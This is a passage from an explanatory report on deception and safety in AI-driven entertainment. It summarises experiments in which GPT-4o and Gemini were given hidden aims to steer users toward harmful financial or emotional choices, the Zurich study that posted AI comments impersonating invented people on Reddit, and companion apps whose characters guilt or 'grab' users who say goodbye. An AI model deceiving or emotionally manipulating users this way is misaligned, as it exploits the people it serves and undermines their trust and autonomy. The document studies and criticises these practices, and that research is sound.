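In the next group of experiments, participants knew they were talking to an AI but did not know its instructions. This is deception about the counterpart, as with the innkeeper who is there to sell upgrades.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants built on GPT-4o. The first tried to help. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular bad option, and its instructions awarded it points for succeeding. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. Participants imagined situations such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, and rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with the assistant. One tracker was a likely scam, available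 only by pre-order and with few or no reviews.

In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61 per cent of cases with the second assistant and 60 per cent with the third, compared with 28 per cent with the helpful one. The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 36 per cent, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42, 42 and 13 per cent. Adding the list of strategies to the hidden aim thus made almost no difference, so an operator can't make a character safe just by leaving manipulation techniques out of its instructions.

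Few participants realised what was happening. About 87 per cent of those in the financial scenarios called the second assistant helpful. Without being asked about motives, 13 per cent mentioned signs of a hidden motive, as did 29 per cent of those whose assistant had the list of strategies. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10 per cent did so with either assistant. People with lower self-esteem were more likely to make harmful financial choices, but the association was weak.

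Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of nine experiments, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In these, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal related to public policy, investments or food supplements. In one version, they told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments. Participants rated their opinions from 0 to 100 and then decided whether to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

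The largest effects were in finance. Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the investment the model was promoting, 316 of 644 (49 per cent) moved at least half the remaining distance towards full support after a conversation in which the model used manipulative tactics. Only 99 of 588 (17 per cent) did so after reading the cards. Akbulut and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.76, which is the odds of changing this much in the first group (316 to 328) divided by the odds in the second (99 to 489).

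| Change in opinion, compared with reading cards | Odds ratio, told to use manipulative tactics | Odds ratio, given only the covert goal |
|---|---|---|
| Finance: existing view grew stronger | 4.76 | 3.53 |
| Finance: switched sides | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Public policy: existing view grew stronger | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Public policy: switched sides | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Health: existing view grew stronger | 1.04 | 0.73 |
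| Health: switched sides | 1.42 | 0.79 |

An odds ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. In health, the model with only a covert goal seems to have done worse. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable on this subject, and the health cards, which imitated customer reviews, were unusually persuasive. The comparison also can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of conversation, since the comparison group only read. A model that discussed investments openly and honestly might also have beaten the cards.

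In the public policy experiments, a second AI found manipulative tactics in 30 per cent of the model's replies when the model was told to use them and in 9 per cent when it was not. Conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people's minds less. In the tapes of Milgram's sessions, participants similarly tended to leave when the experimenter argued with them. In both cases, people may have started to resist first, and the model or experimenter may have used these tactics in response. Even so, threats and appeals to guilt may be a poor way for an AI interrogator to get a name out of a visitor, and they could still cause distress.

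An operator might want to use such a system to check its characters' lines. The AI judge classified about 95 per cent of clear examples correctly, but it agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a set made up largely of difficult cases. Drama contains many such cases, since a sad character's plea for help can look just like a guilt trip.

### When people know what the AI is trying to do

Detecting manipulative language also does not show who has been affected by it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as loneliness or investing. Some assistants had a hidden aim that was harmful to the user, some had one meant to benefit the user, and others had none. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging five to ten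 messages with the assistant.

Beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points, but this counts movement in either direction, so it doesn't measure successful manipulation. The median change was close to zero. The researchers also scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. A general rating of persuasiveness had a correlation of only 0.14 with how much people's beliefs had changed, and the other scores were almost unrelated to it. Language models that read the whole conversation and predicted the change directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but they were still often wrong about individuals. A theatre that wants to know whether a visitor believes the lie about the friend will learn more by asking the visitor than by using these methods.

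Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether telling people about an AI's manipulation during the conversation protects them. All 488 participants asked an AI with a harmful hidden aim for advice. For some, the screen also identified the AI's tactics and aim during the conversation and explained how they might influence the user. These participants' beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the AI's aim than the other participants' beliefs did.

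This is the strongest evidence so far that knowing what an AI is trying to do can protect people. Participants in the other hidden-aim experiments all knew they were talking to a machine, and many changed their minds anyway. A notice that a character is an AI therefore omits the more useful fact, its aim, when the character is also trying to sell something. Part of the 78 per cent may reflect people's wish not to seem gullible, since a screen that labels a message manipulative makes it fairly obvious which answer the researchers expect.

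Twelve people had tried an earlier version of the display. They noticed short labels attached to individual messages but mostly ignored a detailed panel at the side of the screen. They needed the labels less when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the AI subtler for the main experiment. Similarly, visitors may need less explanation of an openly hostile police interrogator than of a sympathetic one.

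A murder mystery game could offer a replay afterwards that marks each lie and each attempt at pressure, since nobody would want those labels during play. The replay would also supply the specific corrections that work best in a debriefing. Lies about what is part of the game, or about who or what the player is talking to, would need correcting straight away.

### What participants were told and asked

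All these researchers debriefed the participants they had misled, but differed in what they told them beforehand and how much they asked about their feelings.

| Study | What participants heard beforehand | Debriefing | Questions about the experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venerina and colleagues | An autonomous AI was answering the same dilemmas | Staff explained that they had simulated the AI, using recordings that a person played | Mood before and after; interviews with some participants |
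| Sabour and colleagues | The study concerned personalised AI help with decisions | The study's real aims, the best option in each scenario, and contact details | Whether the assistant was helpful, informative and sound |
| Akbulut and colleagues | In finance and health, they were testing a new AI platform; in public policy, local civic groups were partners in the research | A video, a text and a compulsory quiz | Opinions of the chatbot, including whether they had enjoyed the conversation |
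| Shen and colleagues | The study's procedures, but not the assistant's hidden aim | The hidden aim, the purpose of the research, contact details and a chance to ask questions | Opinions of the assistant and written reflections |

The three studies in the table in which an AI had a hidden aim involved 11,369 people. Their questionnaires mostly covered participants' beliefs, choices and opinions of the AI, and none included a mood scale like the one used in the Moscow study. The three studies therefore provide good evidence that an AI with a hidden aim can influence people, but almost no evidence about whether this upsets them, either during the conversation or when they learn the truth.

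Enjoyment ratings are a poor way to detect manipulation. In the DeepMind policy experiments, people rated their enjoyment at 4.09 out of 5 when the model used manipulative tactics and 4.08 when it had only a covert goal. A studio that relied on such ratings could not tell which character had used fear and guilt on its players.

Shen and colleagues write that they treated their study as "authorized deception", but their ethics statement doesn't mention warning participants in advance that they would be misled. If they gave no warning, this was ordinary deception followed by a debriefing. Operators who use the term should also give the warning.

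DeepMind's cover stories were more elaborate. The researchers invented civic organisations, let participants believe they were donating part of their bonus to them, and forbade participants to leave the browser window so that nobody could look the organisations up. This made the choices more realistic, but it also left more to correct in the debriefing. Participants gave their final opinions beforehand, so those ratings can't show whether the debriefing reversed the model's influence. The conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues did measure belief again after the correction.

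### Short, calm and mostly typed

The safeguards that made these experiments acceptable also limit what operators can learn from them. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition or was receiving treatment, and used only hypothetical choices. Shen and colleagues avoided extreme subjects, such as self-harm and severe coercion. These precautions were sensible, but a horror game sold to the public will expose people with health conditions to the kinds of scenes that Shen and colleagues avoided.

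The sessions were also brief. The virtual learner's memory test lasted about ten minutes, and some of the conversations with language models ended after five exchanges. The interrogation show lasts an hour, and a player may spend weeks with a game character. Sabour and colleagues found weak signs that people became easier to influence as they moved from one emotional scenario to the next. If that effect is real, short experiments will underestimate how much a long game can influence its players.

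The language models mostly communicated by text and acted like polite advisers. The virtual reality characters had faces and voices and could cause visible stress, but they followed scripts and could not respond to what someone had just confided. No experiment described here used an improvising character that frightens a participant face to face, which is what the interrogation show would offer. The language models are also dated, since companies have already replaced both GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro with more capable ones.

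Designers can first try harsher scenes on simulated participants. By using them, Akbulut and colleagues could make the model more adversarial than would have been acceptable with real people. When instructed to manipulate, it used manipulative tactics in 65 per cent of its replies to simulated participants, about twice as often as with people. A theatre could use this method to learn what its interrogator character might say to a visitor who mentions a recent bereavement, though not how a grieving person would feel on hearing it.

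### AI comments on Reddit without consent

In 2025, it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had studied AI persuasion in a more realistic setting without asking anyone's permission. Over several months, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, another AI first guessed details such as the poster's age, sex and politics from their Reddit history. That AI's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

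The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators informed users in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers defended the study by saying that they had checked each comment for harmful content before it appeared and that asking for consent would have made the experiment unworkable. In a draft of their results, they reported that the AI comments changed people's minds at three to six times the rate of human comments.

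The argument about feasibility is partly persuasive, because people who know that an AI may be present will read comments more suspiciously. But in the experiments with hidden aims, researchers concealed the AI's purpose from people who had agreed to take part in a study, and still observed large effects. The forum's users had not agreed to take part in a study at all. They were also discussing their real opinions with someone they took for a fellow user, and a person who confided in the supposed rape survivor may have revealed things they would not have told a machine.

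The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities in advance. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

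No debriefing could have reached everyone affected. People who still visited the forum could see the moderators' announcement, and the researchers could in principle have written to each person who had replied to a comment. But many others would have read the invented stories without replying, and nobody had a list of them. The producers of *Sanningen om Marika* had a similar problem with newcomers to their forum. A studio that promotes a mystery game by placing AI characters in public discussions would also have this problem, because many of the people it misled would never have heard of the game.

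## How immersive theatre, haunted attractions and live role-play protect participants

Unlike the Zurich researchers, performers usually meet the people they mislead, and over the years they have worked out ways to warn, watch and look after them. In immersive theatre, visitors walk through the set among the actors. In an "extreme haunt", a type of horror show dating from about 2009, actors may also grab, hood or restrain visitors, who often go through alone. In live role-play, or larp, there is usually no separate audience, because everyone plays a character, sometimes for days.

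*The Discourse of Player Safety in the Forge Diaspora, 2003-2013* (White, 2020) describes safety procedures for before, during and after a game, and theatres work in the same three stages. Almost all of these methods come from the experience of people who make the games and shows, not from trials.

### Before anyone goes in

A content note has to warn people without giving away the show. The haunt company Heretic e-mailed ticket holders a list of almost every torture it had ever used, as Winters recalls in *Twelve Extreme Haunt Lessons Essential for All Creators*, written with other haunt makers. Ticket holders learned what might happen without knowing which items their show would include. The list also frightened them more, since whatever they feared most was probably on it. But someone who could not bear one item had to give up the whole show, even if that item wasn't in it.

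A briefing at the door comes next. Haunts put the stop word in an e-mail and repeat it when visitors sign the waiver, and most ask visitors to say it back. Larps also rehearse their safety signals. Koljonen (2020), in *Larp Safety Design Fundamentals*, has players practise every signal together before the game, even if they all know it already. She considers an unpractised signal worse than none, because it makes people feel safer than they are. Organisers often forget to teach the local stop word because the regulars have known it for years.

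Koljonen, who designed or popularised several of these tools, also has players rehearse how to respond to one another. They say "thank you" when someone states a limit. They also learn never to ask why a person left a scene, because if only serious reasons counted, people would have to reveal those reasons in order to leave.

She thinks the most important step comes even earlier, when people decide whether the event suits them. An honest description lets people screen themselves, which is cheaper than clinical interviews like Burger's but depends on people knowing what upsets them.

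### Stop words and quieter ways out

A stop word has to be something nobody would say in character, such as the English word "hold" in the Finnish larps of Koljonen's youth. Everyone who hears the stop word repeats it and stops playing until the emergency is over.

A stop word works for a broken ankle but less well for someone who is merely miserable, because it stops the game for everybody. According to No Proscenium, many immersive theatre shows eject anyone who says it, without a refund, so a frightened visitor may have to choose between putting up with a scene and losing $150. Winters adds that some visitors push themselves past their limits to avoid the stigma of saying the word.

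Larps therefore have quieter signals. To use the "lookdown", a player raises a hand to the brow, looks down and walks out, and nobody follows. To use the "tap-out", a player taps someone twice on the arm. Everyone stops and lets go, and the player either leaves or stays for a milder version of the scene. Some shows provide seats away from the action. *(No) Blurred Lines* (Hawthorne, 2018) describes *Counting Sheep*, a show about the 2014 Ukrainian uprising, where visitors could use such seats at any time.

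A tap-out can't undo what has already happened, so Koljonen pairs it with slow escalation and a ban on surprises such as grabbing people from behind. Both let players see what is coming. The same applies to speech, because a visitor can't unhear a cruel sentence. An AI interrogator that moved straight from the friend's supposed betrayal to the visitor's dead mother would leave the visitor no time to signal.

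People also leave more easily if the story gives them an excuse. A player in a prison larp can leave "to speak to the warden", and the android characters in *Conscience*, a 2018 Spanish larp, could say "battery low". In a Danish horror larp described by No Proscenium, the players were children exploring an abandoned hospital, and they could make the monsters go away by covering their eyes and counting aloud to ten. Visitors to the interrogation show could ask for the duty sergeant, but the staff would have to teach them that exact phrase, because a prisoner in the story would also say "please let me out".

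### Adjusting a scene while it runs

Calibration means agreeing on how far a scene will go. Before a larp, players may settle what others can do to their bodies, which stories they will take part in and how intense the acting should be. During *Inside Hamlet*, a 2015 larp in Denmark, players could slip "rotten" into a sentence to ask for a harsher scene, or "pure" to ask for a gentler one.

For the "OK check-in", one player makes the OK sign at another, who answers with a thumb up, a thumb down or a level hand. A level hand counts as a thumb down, because people who don't want to be a nuisance find it easier to admit to feeling so-so than to feeling bad. At a New Orleans run of *End of the Line*, a larp set in a vampire nightclub, the person asking had a prepared response to either answer, "can I walk you to the off-game room". An organiser with listening skills waited with cookies in this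 quiet room outside the fiction. The check-in needs a free hand and a clear view, so Koljonen calls it useless in a chaotic scene.

Tabletop role-players have a similar tool in the X-card, a card marked with an X. Anyone can touch it, without explaining why, to make the group drop the current subject. Bowman and Hugaas, in *Philosophies of Psychological Safety in Analog Role-playing Game Discourses*, also describe "lines" and "veils". A line excludes a subject altogether, while a veil lets something happen in the story but leaves out the details. Either would suit an AI character, because a visitor could choose them on a form and the operator could add them to the character's instructions before the scene began. The operator would still need to check that the model followed them.

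Designers can't assume that a tool that works for one group will work for another. The New Orleans players negotiated before each violent or sensual scene and found this quick, because their usual games could pause for half an hour. In Berlin in 2017, experienced European players found the same negotiations clumsy and skipped them with people they trusted. Koljonen judged the system a failure for that mixed group.

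### Bleed and aftercare

Role-players use the word "bleed" for feelings carried between player and character. A player who has had a bad week may make the character short-tempered, and a character's jealousy may linger in the player after the game. Bowman and Hugaas, long-standing members of the role-play community, reviewed 105 texts on safety in role-play. They mention players who briefly feel depressed after a live role-play, or who fall in love with someone after playing an intense relationship with them.

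They also explain why players overlook their own limits. Someone playing a hardened vampire may stop noticing what they, unlike the character, can tolerate. Others forget to eat or sleep, or stay in a painful scene because they feel they owe it to the group. The most absorbed people are therefore the least likely to use any signal that a participant must start.

Bleed can happen without a lie or a villain. In *The Situation Room*, a Cold War game that Talbot discusses in *She Wants You To Kiss Her*, one participant led the Soviet team and lost the game by refusing to bomb some oil fields. A boy on the team looked disgusted, and the participant reported seeing the boy's face "again and again" on the drive home. A debriefing about what the actors had made up would not have helped, because the boy was another member of the public and his disappointment was real.

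After a larp, organisers often help players step out of their roles and then talk in a group about what happened and how they feel. Aftercare can also include food, quiet company or a message a few days later. Debriefing may not relieve distress, since in the psychologists' trials a full debriefing often left people's mood unchanged. But those trials mostly tested an explanation from a researcher, and an hour with people who went through the same events may work better. Organisers debrief because it seems kind and players tend to value it, which are reasonable grounds for the custom but don't show that it relieves distress.

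### Assaults on performers

*Evolving Immersive* (Nelson, 2025) traces the worldwide interest in immersive theatre to the arrival of *Sleep No More* in New York in March 2011. In this adaptation of *Macbeth*, around 400 visitors at a time explored a dim former warehouse. They wore white masks, and staff separated them from their friends. The bar sold alcohol beforehand, and an actor usually told visitors that "fortune favors the bold".

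Some visitors to *Sleep No More* groped performers. For *Performers And Staffers At "Sleep No More"* (2018), BuzzFeed News interviewed more than 30 current and former employees and confirmed 17 incidents of groping or other sexual misconduct between 2011 and 2017. The production acknowledged seven and disputed the rest. Other employees said they had felt safe. The reporters started from a tip and relied on people willing to talk, so their figures can't show how common such incidents were.

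Under the show's procedure, a performer pulled off a visitor's mask to signal that staff should remove that person. In 2015 a man whose mask an actor had pulled off objected that nobody had told the audience not to touch the cast. In 2013 another man told security that he had only come back for his mask, and they returned it and let him in again. The production blamed a miscommunication between security guards and stewards. The signal depended on all the staff involved knowing what it meant, which an operator can check by rehearsing an ejection all the way to the street.

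In January 2018, while reporters were questioning the company, a regular visitor noticed that the welcome speech now asked people to "keep a respectful distance". Hawthorne calls the wording soft. No Proscenium argued at the time that producers should state such rules as plainly as they point out the emergency exits. Plain rules may also help shy visitors, since newcomers often say afterwards that they did very little because they didn't know what was allowed.

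Two sexual assaults took place at the immersive *Great Gatsby* in London, after which the producers introduced safeguards including a panic alarm for the cast, according to The Stage's *Immersive theatre facing fresh scrutiny following reports of abuse*. Its director, Alexander Wright, then directed *The Wolf of Wall Street* for Immersive Wolf in 2019. Anna James wrote about that show before it opened, so her article describes the company's safeguarding plan but not how well it worked. Performers would have code words, hand signals, radios and alarm buttons, supported by security staff and cameras. The plan also included some staff trained in mental health support, messages to visitors before the show and aftercare following it. The safeguarding coordinator, Brodie Turner, said that the early messages and a cooling-off period were prompted by the incidents at *Gatsby*.

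She also describes the graded codes that staff used at *Divine Proportions*, a cabaret dinner based on Greek myths. "Medusa" meant keeping an eye on a guest, "Minotaur" meant taking the guest out for a talk before letting them return, and "Cyclops" meant ejecting them immediately. The company devised the codes for misbehaviour, but they would work equally well for distress. Staff who can take a visitor out for a glass of water and bring them back will probably step in sooner than staff who can only end the visit.

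Replacing an actor with an AI character on a screen means visitors can't assault the performer, but it also removes someone who could witness visitors assaulting each other. A former *Sleep No More* employee said that a supervisor sent her into an interrogation scene disguised as a visitor after a woman in the audience complained that three masked men had groped her. The production said it had no record of that complaint and denied using the employee as bait. If two strangers share a room with an AI interrogator, the theatre needs to monitor how they treat each other as well as what the character says.

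### Blackout's rules on touch

Blackout, which pioneered the extreme haunt in 2009, has stranglings, simulated waterboarding and actors who seem to slam people into walls. Its co-creator Josh Randall explains how the actors do this in Haunting's *Blackout's Josh Randall Teaches Us About Physical Touch In Immersive Theater*. An actor holds the visitor tightly around the middle, with a hand behind the head, and guides them instead of pushing. An actor who charges out of the dark stops three feet from the visitor. In rehearsal, Randall rates each grip on a scale of one to ten and has the actors keep to the level he asks for, such as a six.

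The rating is meant to prevent what Randall calls escalation of force. An actor who has strangled 200 people gets bored and squeezes harder, forgetting that it is the next visitor's first time. Actors also push harder when a visitor doesn't react, which he says is the opposite of what they should do.

A language model playing an interrogator may well push harder at a visitor who doesn't react if its instructions reward a confession. Silence is also an unreliable sign of calm. Winters reports that some visitors become unresponsive in intense scenes, while others answer "yes, sir" to every order. An AI interrogator that treated obedience as success would keep going with the visitors who most needed a pause.

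Blackout's "three-tier safety process" is less convincing. If a visitor refuses an order, the actor first repeats it in character. After a second refusal, the actor drops the character, repeats the order and asks whether the visitor understands that they need to obey. After a third, the visitor may have to leave. This protects people from sudden ejection and gives them a moment outside the story, but the actor uses that moment to demand obedience, much as Milgram's experimenter did when he told people they had no other choice. It would be better to ask whether the visitor wants to carry on.

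Randall hires kind people and trusts them to stop a scene whenever they feel unsafe. He admits that the company developed its methods over ten years of trial and error and "a ton of mistakes". He describes how an experienced company thinks about touch, but doesn't report how many visitors have been hurt.

### The dispute over surprise

Many makers think explaining a show in advance spoils it. No Proscenium quotes Susie Medak, then managing director of Berkeley Repertory Theatre, asking what the point of art is "if you don't expect to be surprised". The producers of a 2012 festival in Salford kept the venues secret and asked visitors not to tell others what had happened. Winters says secrecy has a practical use in horror, because what people imagine frightens them more than what actors do to them.

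*Audience*, which the Belgian company Ontroerend Goed performed in Edinburgh in 2011, shows how badly surprise can go. Talbot describes it as playing on people's fear of being picked out, and on their reaction to the humiliation of a spectator who was "apparently" singled out. If that spectator was genuine, the company humiliated someone who had bought a ticket to a play. If the person was an actor, the rest of the audience watched what they took for real cruelty and had to decide whether to intervene, like the participants in the bystander experiment. The studio programmer for the Salford festival did not want that sort of exchange for his audiences.

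When a show hides who is acting, participants can mistake strangers for cast members. *You Once Said Yes* sent people alone through public places to meet actors, with instructions to say yes to everything. The company put its most theatrical characters first so people would realise that the later encounters were also staged. Even so, one participant in London went for a long walk with a stranger, convinced that the stranger was in the cast.

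Robert Reid, who makes participatory games, argues that "you can't play if you are afraid", because a person worried about the next moment holds something back. He compares content warnings to exit signs, which spoil a blackout but stay lit because the audience matters more. Visitors to horror events pay to be afraid, so his claim makes more sense there if it refers to fear of the company running the show rather than fear of the monster. Koljonen, an experienced designer, says she has consistently found that people play more bravely when they know nobody will make them stay in a scene. A trial could test her observation by giving only some groups this reassurance.

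Evan Torner, a scholar of role-playing games quoted in No Proscenium, offers a middle course by distinguishing two kinds of transparency. Transparency of expectation means telling people what kinds of things might happen, while transparency of information means telling them what will happen and keeping no secrets from them. A notice that the interrogator may lie about the visitor's friend provides only transparency of expectation. That is also the most a theatre can offer for lines that an AI character improvises.

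Torner's distinction works well for most people, but a general warning may not help someone with one specific fear, who needs to be able to ask somebody about it.

Some larps avoid the dispute by telling players secrets their characters don't know, an approach the game designer Jason Morningstar discusses in Dice Exploder's *Transparency with Jason Morningstar*. A visitor could know from the start that the friend stays loyal, and enjoy playing someone who believes the lie. This suits people who like acting but would disappoint people who want to be fooled.

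### What audiences and performers report

Interviews with audience members give some support to letting people choose their role early. For *Participation as Intimate Act*, Jacobson and Schaufler-Biback (2024) interviewed 19 people who had attended one of nine performances of *Roll Models*, an improvised comedy-drama based on *Dungeons & Dragons*, in Kingston, Canada. People chose whether to watch or play when they booked, and both options cost the same. Players came half an hour early to learn the rules and create a character with the actor who would portray it.

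Several interviewees said earlier experiences had made them dread audience participation, but most left feeling positive. One woman liked that actors briefly stepped out of the story to encourage her. The actors also watched for hesitation and offered suggestions when a player got stuck. But it was unclear how a player could back out after booking, and the actors checked in with players on stage in front of everyone, where it is hard to say no.

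The interviewees had volunteered, and many of the players already did theatre. The show also involved no physical contact, and nobody tried to frighten anyone. The interviews suggest that the preparation worked for willing people at a friendly show, but they don't establish whether it would help at a hostile one.

More survey evidence exists on performers, but it is rarely specific to immersive work. In 2019 an organiser for Equity, the British performers' union, told The Stage that most of the problems reported to her involved immersive theatre, split equally between safety and bad contracts. Her account covers only complaints that reached her, so it doesn't show how often problems occur. Equity launched a survey of people in immersive theatre that June. A broader survey by another union, Bectu (2025), found that 31 per cent of 1,051 theatre and live-events workers had encountered antisocial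 behaviour, violence, aggression or harassment from audiences in the previous year.

Long use is weak evidence that a safety tool works. Bowman and Hugaas warn of survivor bias. The people who judge a community's safety tools are the ones who stayed, and someone badly hurt in a larp may never come back to criticise the stop word. An operator that wants to know how well its safeguards work should write to everyone who bought a ticket, including those who left early.

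### What an AI character would need instead

Many of these methods depend on a performer watching a participant and easing off when necessary. Blackout's actors judge from a visitor's manner whether to be rough, gentle or hands-off. Koljonen tells players to check on anyone wearing an "aggressively neutral" expression, and Winters lets actors say the stop word on behalf of a visitor who won't say it. A work such as Alexander's *Deep World* has no actor in the conversation to do any of this.

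| Method | What a performer or fellow player does | What an AI show would need |
|---|---|---|
| Stop word | Hears it and stops | A separate program that silences the character, raises the lights and calls staff |
| Tap-out | Stops, then resumes more gently | A milder setting that the character cannot reverse |
| OK check-in | Notices a worrying expression and asks | Questions at fixed times, asked by staff or in plain text outside the story |
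| Calling a stop for someone else | Judges that the visitor is in trouble | A person watching from outside the story who can end the scene |
| Quiet room and aftercare | Sits with the visitor and listens | The same staff and the same room |

A separate program should listen for the stop word, because an AI character told to stay in role might treat "stop" as part of the scene. Even a separate program can fail to recognize a whisper or a strong accent, so the room should also have a stop button and an unlocked door. Visitors should try all three with the real equipment before the show.

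Asking visitors questions at fixed times would interrupt some who are enjoying themselves, but it would also reach those who have gone quiet, and a machine would not have to recognise fear in their faces. The theatre can make the interruption part of the staging. For instance, a real guard could bring a glass of water every ten minutes and quietly ask whether the visitor wants to continue.

The magazine No Proscenium requires shows with physical risks to have a named safety coordinator on site before it will list them, and it expects someone outside the scene to monitor intense contact. If a character exchanges personal messages with a participant, a second member of the company must be able to review them. An AI show could adopt both the monitoring and the message review, with someone other than the character's designer reading the transcripts. But reviewing messages later won't help a participant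 during the show, and nobody has established how many AI conversations one member of staff can safely follow at once.

Winters advises companies to rehearse with people playing difficult visitors: one who freezes, one who obeys everything, one who fights and one who climbs out of the window. A theatre can rehearse an AI interrogator in the same way, and should do so again whenever it changes the model or the instructions, because a character that backed off before an update may not do so afterwards.

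## AI characters in games and companion apps already on sale

Studios already sell games in which AI characters imprison, mislead or impersonate people, and some companion apps have characters that object when a user says goodbye. People who play at home have no staff nearby and nobody to sit with them afterwards, but they can close the program whenever they like without explaining why.

### A captor, a suspect and an impostor

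In *AI2U*, an escape game that the studio AlterStaff put on sale in January 2025, an obsessive admirer holds the player prisoner. The player has to solve puzzles or talk the captor into opening the door, and a language model generates the captor's lines.

Steam, Valve's online store for PC games, sells *AI2U* with a fairly candid description. Buyers learn that a catgirl has kidnapped the player, that they shouldn't trust her sweet words, and that the game contains mild fantasy violence but nothing explicit. They also learn that "tone and topics may vary" with what they type, and that filters help keep the dialogue comfortable "for most players". Players who want a rest can visit a favourite character in a "safe haven" where nobody's life is at stake. Someone who has left a controlling partner would learn enough from the description to avoid the game. The description doesn't make clear whether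 a player can switch to the safe haven in the middle of a threat.

In *Uncover the Smoking Gun*, by ReLU Games, the player is a detective who questions robots suspected of murder and can ask them anything. The robots may lie, but according to The A.V. Club's 2024 review, *Game Theory*, special indicators make it clear when they do. The player learns of each lie immediately but still has to work out what the robot is hiding. In the AI disclosure on the game's Steam page, the studio tells buyers that they can talk freely with the characters, but does not explain how it limits the replies.

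ReLU Games also makes *MIMESIS*, a horror game in which up to four people search for scrap while a creature imitates their movements and voices. Players may hear a friend's voice and not know whether the friend or a machine is speaking. In most settings this would be deception about the counterpart, but the studio warns people on the game's Steam page to "Always doubt the person in front of you". This is authorised deception, because players have all agreed that a voice might be false, even though they don't know which one. KRAFTON (2025), the company behind the game, announced more than a million sales in its first 50 days.

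The game's AI label has been less helpful. In April 2025, before the release, the AI disclosure on Steam's *MIMESIS* page promised that the creatures would copy players' movements and thoughts, followed by "Will you be able to tell the difference?" This is closer to advertising than disclosure. By February 2026 the page's text had no AI section, for reasons that are unclear. Neither version mentioned whether the studio keeps recordings of the voices it copies.

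### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps let people chat with an AI friend, partner or invented character. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether users say goodbye. In three sets of conversation records, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations included a farewell, and in some of the data the share rose to more than half among the longest conversations. The most absorbed users are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to respond.

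The researchers then tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the character and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. No human users took part in these conversations, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

Manipulative replies made up 59 per cent of replies on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent across the five apps. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 50 of the 1,000 replies from the first five apps used language of physical or coercive restraint.

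De Freitas and colleagues point out that most of these companies earn more when people stay longer, and Flourish seems to fit that explanation. Chai fits it less well, because it also carries advertising and sells premium features, but manipulative replies were less than a quarter as common there as on PolyBuzz. The study doesn't establish whether the companies asked for these replies, rewarded them in training or failed to notice them.

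To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. The software then prompted them to say goodbye. After that, they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. Jessie replied to the goodbye with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the apps.

In a later experiment, the researchers recruited 1,186 people and analysed answers from 1,137. Participants read a farewell and an imaginary app's reply, without chatting themselves. They then rated on 100-point scales how likely they would be to stop using the app, whether the company should be liable and whether it deserved to be sued.

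| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent to Jessie | Would stop using the app | Company liable | Deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 45.6 | 58.0 | 16.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 | 63.8 | 17.2 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 37.4 |
| Complains that the user didn't answer | 1.46 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 20.5 |
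| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 47.9 | 65.8 | 16.2 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70.0 | 75.7 | 31.0 |

People stayed longest after the hint, for an average of 98 seconds compared with 16 after an ordinary goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues report that messages increased up to fourteenfold, a ratio that is large partly because people sent so few messages after the ordinary goodbye. A third experiment found the same effect whether people had chatted for 5 minutes or 15. None of the experiments tested whether these replies brought anyone back the next day.

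People stayed out of curiosity after the hint, and some stayed long enough to complain after the more forceful replies, but they did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. About three-quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. For example, one person whose arm Jessie had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight that evening.

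The hint also attracted almost no blame. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't significantly affect any other rating in the table. A company that acted only on complaints would therefore remove the grabbing and the pleading and keep the tactic that works best. The liability ratings measure what members of the public think a company deserves, which may differ from what a court would decide. Answers to the two liability questions agreed so poorly that the researchers analysed them separately.

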